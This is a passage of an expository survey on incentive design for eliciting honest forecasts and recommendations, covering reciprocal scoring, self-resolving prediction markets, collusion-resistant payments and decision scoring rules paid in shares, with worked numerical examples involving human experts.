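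Their second theorem is that the best forecaster is more likely to win when the principal scores against a less noisy estimate of the truth. They tested this on data from two past competitions, a 2023 contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten (50 questions, 1,683 forecasters) and one from a US intelligence research programme (58 questions, 304 forecasters). They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored everyone by both methods, and compared the scores with ordinary accuracy on 10 other questions. WOMAC scores predicted that accuracy better in both datasets, though the advantage was smaller in the second. The forecasters had entered ordinary contests, so the data cannot show how people would report if they knew the principal would use WOMAC.

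### Reciprocal scoring

WOMAC still needs outcomes for some questions. For others, no outcome will ever be available, or it will come too late to pay anyone. One example is whether a national mask mandate would have reduced deaths from COVID-19. Comparing forecasts of deaths with and without a mandate can mislead, because governments are more likely to impose one when deaths are high. The relevant comparison is between imposing a mandate immediately and not imposing one, with everything else the same, and nobody can observe both cases.

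Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a method for such questions in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The principal recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into separate teams, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Many sets of reports are equilibria under this payment. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, only the last equilibrium remains. This assumes that everyone who does the serious work reaches the same answer.

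Karger and colleagues ran two studies. The first was a randomised experiment in June 2021, in which 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy against the real outcomes, and a second for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. A control group entered a random draw.

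| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These are medians on a standardised scale, and lower is better. Both scored groups clearly did better than the control group. On the main measure, the central forecast, the difference between the two scored groups was negligible (p = 0.40). On the second measure, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03). That measure sums the squared distances from the outcome to each of a forecast's five percentiles, so it favours narrow ranges. The group scored against outcomes gave a narrower typical range on eight of the ten questions, which may explain at least part of the gap.

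In the experiment, people forecast about as well when told to match an expert panel as when told to match reality. This did not test the full method, because the panel was not trying to predict the participants. Both scored groups also competed for five prizes, so they faced the incentive problems of any such contest.

The second study, in August 2020, used the full method. Two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams had no contact with each other, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to have the largest effect, with more than 40,000 fewer deaths in 2020.

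Agreement between teams is weak evidence of accuracy, since both teams may rely on the same sources and make the same mistakes. The median forecast for total deaths in 2020, which could be checked, was 280,000, but the reported number was almost 379,000. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

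### Predicting opinion or predicting the world?

The obvious objection is that these forecasters are predicting other people's opinions. John Maynard Keynes compared investors to newspaper readers who win a prize for choosing the faces that other readers find prettiest. Such readers soon stop considering which faces they like themselves.

The problem arises with the coin from the earlier sections. Each of two experts sees one flip, forecasts a later flip, and loses money according to the squared distance between their forecasts. An expert who saw heads believes the later flip will be heads with probability 5/9. If the other expert is honest, she will report 5/9 with probability 5/9 and 4/9 with probability 4/9, so he should report the average, about 0.506, to minimize his expected loss. If she also moves her report towards the middle, he should move his even further. In every equilibrium,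 both experts give the same fixed number whatever they saw. Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014 that such payments elicit only what is already common knowledge among the experts.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the usual reply that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. This works in the coin example if the reference is well enough informed. Suppose the expert has to predict the forecast of a team that has pooled hundreds of flips. The team will say about 2/3 or about 1/3, depending on the coin. After seeing heads, the expert gives the first case probability 2/3, so his expected value for the team's forecast is 5/9, which equals his own belief.

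The reply therefore depends on the other team knowing nearly everything the forecaster knows. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 members has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%. Even so, a forecaster who is sure that the other team believes a popular misconception scores better by repeating it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about existential risk, where a shared mistake could go unnoticed for decades.

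### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) build a well-informed reference into the payment itself in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Experts arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it gives "yes" the probability $r$, an expert who moved the market's forecast from $q'$ to $q$ receives

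$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}.$$

The scoring rule pays each expert for how much he improved on the previous forecast. The last few experts receive a flat fee instead, because the final forecast comes too soon after theirs.

The distance matters because evidence that arrives after a false report moves the final forecast back towards the truth. Suppose the question is whether a coin is the one that lands heads with probability 2/3, and two early flips have brought the market to 4/5. The third expert sees heads, so he believes the probability that it is that coin is 8/9. If the next expert's forecast settles the market, he expects to score 0.028 by reporting honestly. But if he pretends that he saw tails and reports 2/3, the next expert believes him and lowers her own forecast too, so he expects 0.033. With two more flips between his report and the end, he expects only 0.020 from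 the lie, so honesty is best.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough experts in between, honest reporting is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a version of Nash equilibrium for games played in sequence, in which each expert also draws sensible conclusions from the earlier moves. Everyone repeating the previous forecast is also an equilibrium, but an uninformative one. Nobody improves on the forecast, so everyone scores zero, which is less than they would score by reporting honestly.

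The theorem assumes that experts have a common prior and care only about their average payment. It also assumes that their signals are independent given the true answer, and that no signal is too weak or too strong. If many experts have read the same misleading article, independence fails, and a long market may only increase confidence in the article's mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market with real forecasters, and they called this the most important next step.

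### Riskless gains for a coalition

All these guarantees apply to experts who act alone. Chun and Shachter showed that even when each expert is paid under a separate proper rule, experts with different beliefs can agree on reports that increase their total payment whatever happens.

Suppose two experts assign an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 and are paid by the quadratic rule. Honest reports earn them a total of 1.80 if the event happens and 1.00 if it does not. If both report 0.7 instead, the total is 1.82 or 1.02. One expert gains and the other loses, but their total rises by 0.02 either way, and they can share the extra. The principal pays more and never learns that they disagreed.

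This is always possible because of the convex curve behind every proper rule. Each report corresponds to a tangent to the curve, and the heights of the tangent's two ends are the payments for the two outcomes. If the curve is strictly convex, the average of two different tangents lies strictly below it. Sliding this average line up until it touches the curve gives a tangent that is higher at both ends. If both experts give the report at the point of contact, they earn more in total whichever outcome occurs.

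To prevent this, the principal must make each expert's payment depend on all the reports, using a formula called a contract function. Neyman and Tim Roughgarden found contract functions under which each expert still does strictly best by reporting honestly and no coalition can be sure of a gain. Under these functions, a coalition's total payment depends only on the average of its members' reports, and any change in that average lowers that total in at least one outcome.

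For a yes/no event, a simple payment on this plan starts with expert $i$'s quadratic score. Let $z_i$ be the sum of the other experts' reports. The principal adds $z_i^2$ if the event happens and $z_i^2-2nz_i$ if it does not. The expert cannot influence either addition, so honesty is still dominant. In the example, reports of 0.6 and 0.8 now earn the pair 2.80 if the event happens and −3.60 if it does not, and so do two reports of 0.7. If both report 0.8, the pair earns 0.40 more if the event happens and 0.80 less if it does not. The principal can add a constant to avoid negative payments.

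This payment removes guaranteed gains from collusion but leaves risky ones. Two experts who both believe the event has probability 0.9 expect a total of 2.72 if they report honestly and 3.00 if they agree to report 1. Under separate quadratic rules, they would have no reason to collude, because honesty maximises their expected total when they share a belief.

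## What can one expert be paid to reveal when the report decides the action?

Unlike a forecaster in a contest, an adviser can change the event he predicts, because the principal acts on his advice. She then sees only the outcome of the action she took.

When an expert's report decides the action, an ordinary scoring rule rewards him for recommending the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. For several outcomes, the quadratic rule can pay $2x_j-\sum_k x_k^2$, where $x_j$ is the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred. If the best action has four equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast for it earns 0.25, while an honest forecast for a bad action with a certain outcome earns 1.

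*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a traffic forecaster with the same temptation. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, he can forecast a severe jam there, which sends all the drivers to the more predictable Route B.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) traces this problem to cases in which the principal always follows the expert's advice and observes only the chosen action's outcome. The expert's report then determines which outcome she will use to score it. A principal deciding whether to take an umbrella does not face this problem. Her choice doesn't affect whether it rains, so she can pay for an accurate forecast in the usual way.

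### Why only the expected utility can be elicited

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how much a better payment formula could achieve. In the simplest version of their model, the principal has no private evidence. She assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for her, and always follows the expert's recommendation. A decision scoring rule is proper if, whatever the expert believes about the actions, he expects to earn the most by recommending an action with the highest expected utility for the principal and forecasting its outcome honestly.

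They prove that a proper rule can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about only two things: which action is best and what its expected utility is. He can misstate anything else about the action, such as how risky it is, without lowering his expected payment.

Suppose the principal pays the expert the utility she obtains, plus a tenth of his quadratic score as a bonus for the forecast. One action yields 0 or 20 with equal probability, and another always yields 9.99. The expert expects 10 + 0.05 = 10.05 if he recommends the gamble and 9.99 + 0.10 = 10.09 if he recommends the safe action, so he recommends the worse action. A smaller bonus would cause fewer mistakes of this kind but would not eliminate them, because two actions can be arbitrarily close in value.

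The proof extends this to every formula. Let $V(P)$ be what the expert expects to earn by honestly recommending and forecasting an action whose outcome has distribution $P$.

1. If one action has higher expected utility than another, its $V$ must be at least as high. Otherwise an expert who could choose between them would recommend the worse one.
2. If two actions have the same expected utility, their $V$ must be the same. Consider gambles between the best and the worst possible outcome. As the chance of the best outcome rises, the gamble's expected utility and its $V$ both change without jumps. An action worth 10 must have a $V$ no lower than that of any gamble worth less than 10, and no higher than that of any gamble worth more. Its $V$ must therefore equal that of the gamble worth exactly 10.
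3. Suppose the recommended action really yields 0 or 20 with equal probability, but the expert forecasts 0, 10 and 20 with probability one third each. The false forecast is a mixture of two distributions that are also worth 10: the true one, with weight 2/3, and a certain 10, with weight 1/3. If the false forecast were correct, it would earn the common $V$ of all actions worth 10. This is a weighted average of what the same forecast earns under the two distributions in the mixture. It cannot earn more than $V$ under either of them, because the rule is proper, so it must earn exactly $V$ under both. The lie costs the expert nothing.

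The third step works for any false forecast that has the right expected utility and gives some probability to everything that can actually happen. Forecasts that rule out a possible outcome are a small exception, because the principal can fine an expert if an outcome he declared impossible occurs, and an honest expert never pays this fine. The theorem also does not cover actions that are certain to give the highest or lowest possible utility.

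The limit matters only when there are more than two outcomes. If a project can only succeed or fail, its expected utility determines its probability of success, so the principal learns the whole distribution. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who studied this case in 2010, also proved that a principal who picks her action by a rule that doesn't randomise can never give an expert a strict incentive to be honest about all the actions. He can misreport an action she will not take, and if her choice stays the same, the outcome used to set his pay will not reveal the misreport.

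### Payment in shares

The principal can therefore ask for a recommendation and a single number $m$, the expected utility of the recommended action. She then observes the utility $y$ she actually obtains. What formulas can she use to compute the payment from $m$ and $y$?

For any given report, the payment must be a straight line in $y$. Suppose the expert reports 10. By the argument above, he must expect the same payment whether the action yields 10 for certain, an even chance of 0 or 20, or an even chance of 5 or 15. The payment at $y = 10$ must then lie halfway between the payments at 0 and 20, and also halfway between those at 5 and 15. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble with an expected value of 10, so all the payments lie on one line.

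A payment that is nonlinear in the principal's utility would distort the expert's recommendation. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a payment that grows exponentially with that utility. If the expert is paid $e^y$ when the principal's utility is $y$, an action that guarantees a utility of 1 earns him about 2.7. An action with an even chance of 0 or 1.8 earns him about 3.5 on average, so he recommends it, although the principal's expected utility is only 0.9.

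Every proper rule therefore has the form

$$s(m,y)=f(m)\,y-g(m).$$

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this as a sale of shares in the principal's project. Each share pays 1 for every unit of utility she obtains. By reporting $m$, the expert buys $f(m)$ shares for a total price of $g(m)$. The shares give him a reason to recommend the best action, and the number he buys reveals what he thinks they are worth.

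The number of shares must not fall as the reported value rises. An expert who values a share at 10 must prefer the purchase meant for him to the one meant for an expert who values it at 6, and the other way round:

$$10f(10)-g(10)\ge 10f(6)-g(6),\qquad 6f(6)-g(6)\ge 6f(10)-g(10).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $4\,[f(10)-f(6)]\ge 0$. The inequalities also imply that the extra shares cost between 6 and 10 each on average. The same argument applies to any two values, however close, so the principal's choice of $f$ determines the total price up to a constant.

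This is the tangent construction for ordinary scoring rules, with the convex curve $F$ drawn over expected utilities instead of probabilities. The payment is the height at $y$ of the tangent at $m$:

$$s(m,y)=F(m)+f(m)(y-m),$$

where $f(m)$ is the slope of the tangent. The new requirement is that the curve may never slope downwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this result from a general theory of payments that are linear in the expert's beliefs, which Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash developed in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012).

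### A worked rule

If expected utilities are always positive, the principal can use the curve $F(m)=m^2/2$, which gives the rule "report times utility, minus half the report squared":

$$s(m,y)=m\,y-\tfrac12m^2.$$

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, had already derived a rule that pays exactly twice this amount. If the recommended action is really worth $\mu$, the expert expects

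$$m\mu-\tfrac12m^2=\tfrac12\mu^2-\tfrac12(m-\mu)^2.$$

An honest report for an action worth 10 earns 50 on average, and an honest report for one worth 6 earns 18. A false report costs the expert half the squared error. With these two actions, his expected payments are:

| | Reports 6 | Reports 10 | Reports 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the action worth 10 | 42 | 50 | 48 |
| Recommends the action worth 6 | 18 | 10 | 0 |

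Whatever value he reports, he does better to recommend the action worth 10, because he will own shares in the result.

The rule also fixes the problem in the earlier example, where project A succeeds with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.1. If success has utility 1 and failure 0, the expert expects 0.125 from recommending A honestly and 0.005 from recommending B.

In terms of shares, the price under this rule starts at zero and equals $q$ once the expert has bought $q$ shares. If he thinks each share is worth 10, he buys until the price reaches 10, and the price at which he wants to stop is his report. He pays an average of 5 per share, so he has paid 50 for shares he thinks are worth 100.

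If the price did not rise, the principal would learn less. Suppose she offers up to ten shares at 7 each. An expert who thinks a share is worth more than 7 buys all ten, and one who thinks it is worth less buys none, so she learns only whether his estimate is above or below 7. An expert who buys none also has no reason to care which action she takes.

She could instead give him a fixed number of shares for free. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) suggest, for example, that a company choosing between solar and wind energy could offer its adviser a percentage of the profit. He then wants to recommend the more profitable investment, but his payment gives him no reason to predict the profit accurately.

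The price list must also be the same for every action. Suppose the principal charges half price for shares in one action, which is worth 8. The expert would buy 16 shares, worth 128, for 64. His expected profit of 64 is more than the 50 he could make from the action worth 10, so he would recommend the worse action.

### Why the expert may not sell short

A trader who expects a company to do badly can sell its shares short, which amounts to holding a negative number of them, and profit if the price falls. The principal cannot let her adviser do this, because he chooses the project. If he profits from failure, he will recommend the project most likely to fail.

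The rule in the example goes wrong in this way if values can be negative. Suppose the principal has to choose between two options, one worth −6 and the other −10. With honest reports, the expert would get −6 shares and expect to earn 18 if the first were chosen, or get −10 shares and expect to earn 50 if the second were chosen, so he would recommend the second, which is worse for the principal.

The principal can prevent this by giving him enough free shares at the start. If no action can be worth less than −20, she can give him 20 shares and use the rule $(m+20)\,y-m^2/2$. The option worth −6 then earns him −102 on average and the option worth −10 earns him −150, so he recommends the better one. She can add a constant to the payments so that he does not expect to lose money. A pessimistic expert can still reveal his pessimism by selling some of these shares back to her, as long as he never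 holds a negative number.

### When the principal can learn more

The limit to expected utility holds for a principal who needs the right recommendation whatever the expert believes. If she can rule out some beliefs, she may be able to elicit more. Boeken and colleagues consider a principal who knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount $\Delta$. She can pay the expert the utility obtained, plus $\Delta$ times a strictly proper score that lies between 0 and 1. Recommending an action whose outcome is easier to forecast can raise the score part of his expected payment by at most $\Delta$, which is less than the expected utility he would lose by recommending a worse action. He therefore recommends the best action and honestly reports his full distribution over its outcomes.

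Boeken and colleagues suggest that such a gap might exist when the choice is whether to take a bold step, such as a risky operation. But the principal has to know how large the gap is before she hears from the expert. If she overestimates it, she may get bad advice, but if she chooses a small $\Delta$ to be safe, she can pay only a little for an accurate forecast.

They also propose a method for cases in which the principal can observe several results. The spread of the results shows how hard the outcome was to predict, so she can correct the score for difficulty. For a yes/no outcome that happens in a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ trials, after a forecast of $x$, the penalty is

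$$(\hat p-x)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

If the true probability is $p$, the penalty averages $(p-x)^2$, so an expert who knows $p$ and reports it has an expected penalty of zero, however unpredictable the action's outcome is. But the penalty gives him no reason to recommend a good action, so the principal would have to combine it with shares. An expert who is unsure of $p$ expects to pay a penalty even if he is honest, so he has a reason to favour actions he knows well.

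What the principal can elicit also depends on her preferences. Chen and colleagues allow her to rank probability distributions by criteria other than expected utility. They prove that she can get an honest recommendation exactly when a convex function can represent her ranking. This excludes, for example, a principal who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either for certain. If the function is strictly convex, she can also elicit the full forecast. Expected utility is convex in the probabilities but not strictly convex, so a principal who maximises it can get only the recommendation. The quadratic rule from the start of this section would suit a principal who only wanted the most predictable outcome, since it pays the expert most for recommending the action with that outcome.

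She can also change the problem by choosing her action partly at random or by making the payment depend on other experts' reports.

### What the expert wants

Shares align the expert's interests with the principal's only if he wants to maximize his average payment. Suppose he receives a tenth of a share and values a payment $s$ at $-e^{-s}$, so he dislikes risk. If an action gives the principal an even chance of utility 0 or 20, the expert is paid 0 or 2, which he values the same as a certain payment of about 0.57. He would rather recommend an action that always gives the principal 6 and pays him 0.6, even though the risky action gives the principal 10 on average.

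A principal who knows how risk-averse the expert is can correct for it, as with the ordinary rules in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. Here she would make the expert's utility, rather than his payment, a linear function of her own utility.

The expert may also prefer one decision for his own reasons. Craig Boutilier studies this in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), for events that the decision does not affect. His solution is to compensate the expert whenever the principal takes an action the expert likes less. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) considers a principal who creates the conflict herself by paying the expert for accuracy while also rewarding him through what she approves based on his report.

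Finally, the expert can lose money. If he reports 10 under the worked rule and the project yields 0, he owes 50. If utilities and reports always lie between 0 and 20, the largest possible loss is 200, so the principal could ensure that the expert never owes anything by dividing every payment by 100 and adding 2. But the expert's gain from recommending the action worth 10 rather than the one worth 6 would then shrink from 32 to 0.32.

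An expert who is paid a fixed share with no such cushion would rather withdraw than advise if he discovers that every action is likely to lose money. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this is not a concern if the principal can always walk away with a utility of zero, because the expert can then recommend that she walk away.

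## How does the design extend to several experts who advise on one decision?

A single adviser can name the action he thinks best. But when several advisers each hold part of the evidence, none of them may know which action is best until someone combines their signals.

Suppose a company can either assemble a machine from two parts or buy a finished one. Each part is equally likely to be metric or imperial, independently of the other. One expert inspects the first part and another inspects the second. Assembling the machine (action A) yields a utility of 10 if the parts match and 0 if they do not. Buying a finished machine (action B) always yields 6.

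An expert who has seen only one part thinks the other matches it with probability one half, so he values A at 5 and prefers B. If the principal asks each expert only for a recommendation, both recommend B whatever they saw, and she gets 6. If she knew both signals, she would choose A when the parts match and B when they do not, and get 8 on average.

### A signal and a plan from each expert

Oesterheld and Conitzer have each expert report a plan along with his signal. The plan names an action for every combination of signals that the other experts might report. An expert who saw a metric part would report "metric" and submit the plan "A if the other part is metric, B if it is imperial". The game then runs as follows:

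1. Each expert privately observes his signal.
2. Each expert sends the principal a signal and a plan.
3. The principal looks up, in each expert's plan, the action for the signals that the other experts reported. This gives her one recommendation per expert.
4. She takes the action that most experts recommend, and breaks ties however she likes, for example by tossing a coin.
5. She obtains a utility of $y$ and pays expert $i$ the amount $c_i\,y$, where $c_i$ is a fixed positive share.

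In the full version, the experts also make predictions, and the principal pays for accuracy too. Fixed shares are the simplest proper decision scoring rule and are enough to make honest reporting an equilibrium.

For each combination of the other experts' signals, an honest plan specifies an action with the highest expected utility given all the experts' signals. The experts must therefore agree on what any combination of signals implies about the outcome of each action. Oesterheld and Conitzer include this agreement in the common prior, because it would otherwise be unclear how to combine the experts' beliefs. They also assume that every combination of signals is possible, so honest reports can never contradict each other.

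The principal does not need to know what the signals mean, because the plans specify which action to take. In the simpler game in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts*, the experts report only their evidence, and someone has to work out the best action from it. The paper suggests that the experts could meet and summarise their evidence in a form the principal can interpret.

### Why honesty is a best reply

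Let $e$ be the list of all experts' true signals, and let $v(a,e)$ be the principal's expected utility from action $a$ given those signals. Suppose that every expert except one, $i$, is honest.

1. If expert $i$ is honest too, the principal looks up every plan at the true signals. Each plan then names an action that maximises $v(a,e)$. Whichever recommendation wins the vote, the principal expects $\max_a v(a,e)$, and expert $i$ expects $c_i\max_a v(a,e)$.
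2. If he reports anything else, he can change the action but not his share. If the new action is $b$, he expects $c_i\,v(b,e)$, which cannot be more than $c_i\max_a v(a,e)$.
3. This holds for every combination of the others' signals. It therefore also holds on average, whatever probabilities he gives to those combinations.

The same argument applies to every other expert, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium.

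The third step makes this equilibrium more robust than the one in peer prediction, because an expert who learned the others' reports before sending his own would still have no reason to lie. This is called an *ex post* equilibrium. It matters in practice because the plans can be very long. With ten experts and two possible signals each, every plan has to cover 512 combinations of the other experts' signals. If the principal pays only in fixed shares, the experts can instead discuss their evidence openly and agree on a recommendation. Secrecy becomes important if she also pays them to predict each other's signals.

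The proof also explains why the three jurors in Magazinnik's example, who all wanted the right verdict, sometimes did better to vote against their own signals. When the prior probability of guilt is 0.8 and each signal is correct with probability 0.7, the evidence favours acquittal only if all three signals point to innocence, but a majority vote on the signals acquits if at least two do.

In the game with plans, a juror who saw evidence of innocence would report it and submit the plan "acquit only if both others also saw evidence of innocence". A juror who saw evidence of guilt would submit "convict in every case". The verdict is then right about 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% if the jurors vote according to their signals and 80% if they always convict. No other way of using the three signals gives the right verdict more often, so no juror can gain by misreporting.

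### What a lie costs

In the machine example, suppose one expert reports the wrong signal and submits the plan that goes with it, as if he had seen the other kind of part. If the parts match, both plans now recommend B, and the principal gets 6 instead of 10. If the parts differ, both plans recommend A, and she gets 0 instead of 6. Her average payoff falls to 3.

If both experts flip their signals in this way, the reported signals match exactly when the true ones do, and the average is 8 again:

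| | Second expert honest | Second expert flips |
|---|---|---|
| First expert honest | 8 | 3 |
| First expert flips | 3 | 8 |

With a share of 10% each, an expert expects 0.8 if both are honest and 0.3 if he alone flips his report, so honesty is an equilibrium. It is not a dominant strategy, because if his colleague flips, an expert expects 0.3 from honesty and 0.8 from flipping too. Joint flipping is therefore also an equilibrium, in which the principal always takes the right action based on false reports.

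Honesty can be an expert's best reply even if he is not certain that his colleague is honest. If he thinks the colleague flips his report with probability $q$, an honest plan is worth $8-5q$ to the principal when she follows it, while a plan that always names B is worth 6. So honesty is his best reply as long as $q$ is at most 40%.

The principal keeps 6.4 on average after paying both experts, more than the 6 she could get without advice. If she gave each of them more than 12.5%, she would do better not to consult them. The proof does not require large shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark in *Minimum-Regret Contracts* that even a trillionth of the principal's profit would be enough in models like this one, where the experts already have their information or can get it for free.

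An expert's share may depend on what the other experts report, but not on his own report. Suppose the principal gave the first expert 10% if he reported a metric part and 30% if he reported an imperial one. After seeing a metric part, he would expect 0.8 from reporting it honestly and 0.9 from calling it imperial, although the false report would cut the principal's average from 8 to 3.

### When a lie costs nothing

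Honesty is only weakly best, because some lies leave the principal's expected utility unchanged. If B always yielded 11, it would be the best action whatever the parts were like, and the experts could report their signals at random without losing anything.

The majority vote can also make one expert's false plan harmless. With three or more experts and one clearly best action, the honest experts outvote him, so he has no reason to think about his own plan. The vote does not protect the principal against a false signal, because she uses each expert's signal to look up a recommendation in every other expert's plan.

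With two experts, how much an expert loses by reporting a false signal depends on how the principal breaks ties. Suppose the first expert reports the wrong signal but submits the right plan for the part he saw. His plan then recommends the right action and his colleague's recommends the wrong one. If the principal tosses a coin to choose between them, she gets 5.5 on average. If she always follows the first expert's plan when the two disagree, she gets 8, and he loses nothing by lying.

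These lies are harmless as long as only one expert tells them. In a larger group of three, if each expert assumes that the others will outvote a careless plan, all three may submit careless plans. To give each expert a strict reason to take care, the principal must also pay for accurate predictions.

### Does every mechanism that works have to pay like this?

The principal could instead interview the experts one after another, hold several rounds of discussion, or let them trade with each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow any such procedure and call it truthful if it has a Nash equilibrium in which the principal takes an optimal action for every combination of signals. They then prove a converse to the result about shares. Under one condition, any truthful mechanism must pay an expert according to a proper decision scoring rule, however complicated the procedure.

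The condition is that the information structure is *generic* for that expert, which means that his signal could lead him to any belief about the other experts' signals and, given those signals, any belief about what each action would lead to. Even if the others have provided a lot of evidence, there is some chance, perhaps small, that his own signal will overturn it.

The reasoning goes as follows. Keep all the experts' equilibrium strategies fixed. What expert $i$ does in the mechanism then depends on his belief, so his payment depends on that belief, the others' signals and the outcome. An expert who holds the belief $P$ can always behave as if he held some other belief $R$. The principal will then take the action that would be best if $R$ were true. Because the strategies form an equilibrium, this imitation cannot pay:

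$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{payment from acting on } P]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_P[\text{payment from acting on } R].$$

Both expectations use the true belief $P$. If every belief is possible, the inequality must hold for every pair $P$ and $R$, which is the definition of a proper decision scoring rule.

The principal therefore faces the same limit with each of several experts as with one. She can elicit only the expected utility of the best action, and nothing else about the outcome. For each expert, the other experts' signals are treated as evidence that the principal already has.

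The ban on short-selling also applies when there are several experts. In the machine example, suppose the principal gave the first expert a share of −10%. He would expect −0.8 from honesty and −0.3 from flipping, so he would flip, and the principal's average would fall to 3.

### The revelation principle and what it leaves out

Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem is related to the revelation principle, a basic result in mechanism design. According to this result, the principal can replace any mechanism with a *direct* one, in which people report their private information, and still get the same outcome from an equilibrium in which they report honestly. The direct mechanism computes what each person would have done in the original game and does it for them. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie would only make the mechanism play a strategy that the person could have chosen in the original game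 but would not have gained from.

The theorem applies in the same way to an expert's belief. The principal could ask the expert what he believes and carry out his strategy for him, instead of letting him negotiate or trade. The decision scoring rule is the rule that turns his stated belief into a payment.

The revelation principle preserves the equilibrium that the principal started from, but the direct mechanism may have other equilibria. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example much like the machine. Two people each have a private type, 0 or 1, and report one of the two numbers. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, and also for both to lie, but here the principal earns less when both lie.

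No direct mechanism gives the principal the full benefit of honesty and also removes the bad equilibrium. She can remove it by letting each expert send a third message instead of either of the two numbers. Each expert gains more from this message than from lying, whatever the other expert does, and more from telling the truth than from this message once nobody lies, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium.

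Whitmeyer proves that a principal can safely restrict herself to direct mechanisms in every environment only if she assumes people will play her favourite equilibrium. This holds for any method of valuing a mechanism, provided the value lies between the values of its worst and best equilibria and changes smoothly with them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition of a truthful mechanism is optimistic in the same way, since it requires only that at least one equilibrium have optimal decisions. Their theorem restricts what an expert can earn in that equilibrium. It does not establish whether the experts will play it, and it allows the principal to add messages or payments that matter only when they do not.

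### When one expert has the last word

Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the condition fails. The first expert has a one-half chance of learning which action is best, and otherwise learns nothing. The second expert always knows the probability of every outcome of each action.

If the first expert recommends an action, the principal follows the recommendation. She pays him in proportion to her utility, and uses the quadratic rule to pay the second expert for forecasting the outcome of that action. If the first expert has no recommendation, the principal follows the second expert's advice and pays the second expert by a proper decision scoring rule. The first expert should still get his share of her utility in this case, since he might otherwise guess at an action to get paid.

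When the first expert has made a definite recommendation, nothing the second reports will change the principal's choice, so he cannot steer her towards an action that is easy to predict. The principal can then pay him for a full and accurate forecast, as she would a weather forecaster. She learns how risky the chosen action is as well as its expected utility.

The principal cannot use the quadratic rule both when the first expert makes a recommendation and when the first expert is silent. Suppose again that project A succeeds with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.1. Honest forecasts earn the second expert 0.75 on average, whether or not the first expert recommends A. If he instead reports 0.30 for A and 0.31 for B, he earns an average of 0.71 when the first expert recommends A and about 0.87 when the first expert is silent, because the principal then funds B. His overall average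 rises to 0.79, and the principal funds the wrong project half the time.

A principal could also create this situation by deciding in advance to ignore one expert's report when she chooses the action. She could then pay him for a complete forecast, but her decision would not benefit from his evidence. In the machine example, ignoring either expert would leave her with 6 instead of 8.

### How realistic is the condition?

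In practice, the beliefs an expert can hold are usually restricted. The machine example is far from generic, because each expert has only two possible signals, and the two experts' signals together determine what each action will yield. In that example, any payment that rises with the principal's utility makes honesty an equilibrium. For instance, she could pay each expert $y^2/100$. Each expert then expects 0.68 if both are honest, while an expert who flips his report when the other is honest expects 0.18.

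The squared payment isn't a proper decision scoring rule, and it fails under some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the first expert may also find that his part is damaged, so that assembly will succeed with probability one half whatever the other part is like. A is then worth 5 to the principal and B is worth 6. Under the squared payment, the expert expects 0.50 if she chooses A and 0.36 if she chooses B, so he wants her to choose A. With a 10% share, he expects 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, so he wants her to choose B.

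Each belief that an expert might hold rules out some payment formulas. If he might hold any belief at all, only proper decision scoring rules remain. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this extreme case a useful model, though they accept that it is usually unrealistic, because the other experts' evidence will often rule out absurd claims and some experts can supply only one specific type of information.

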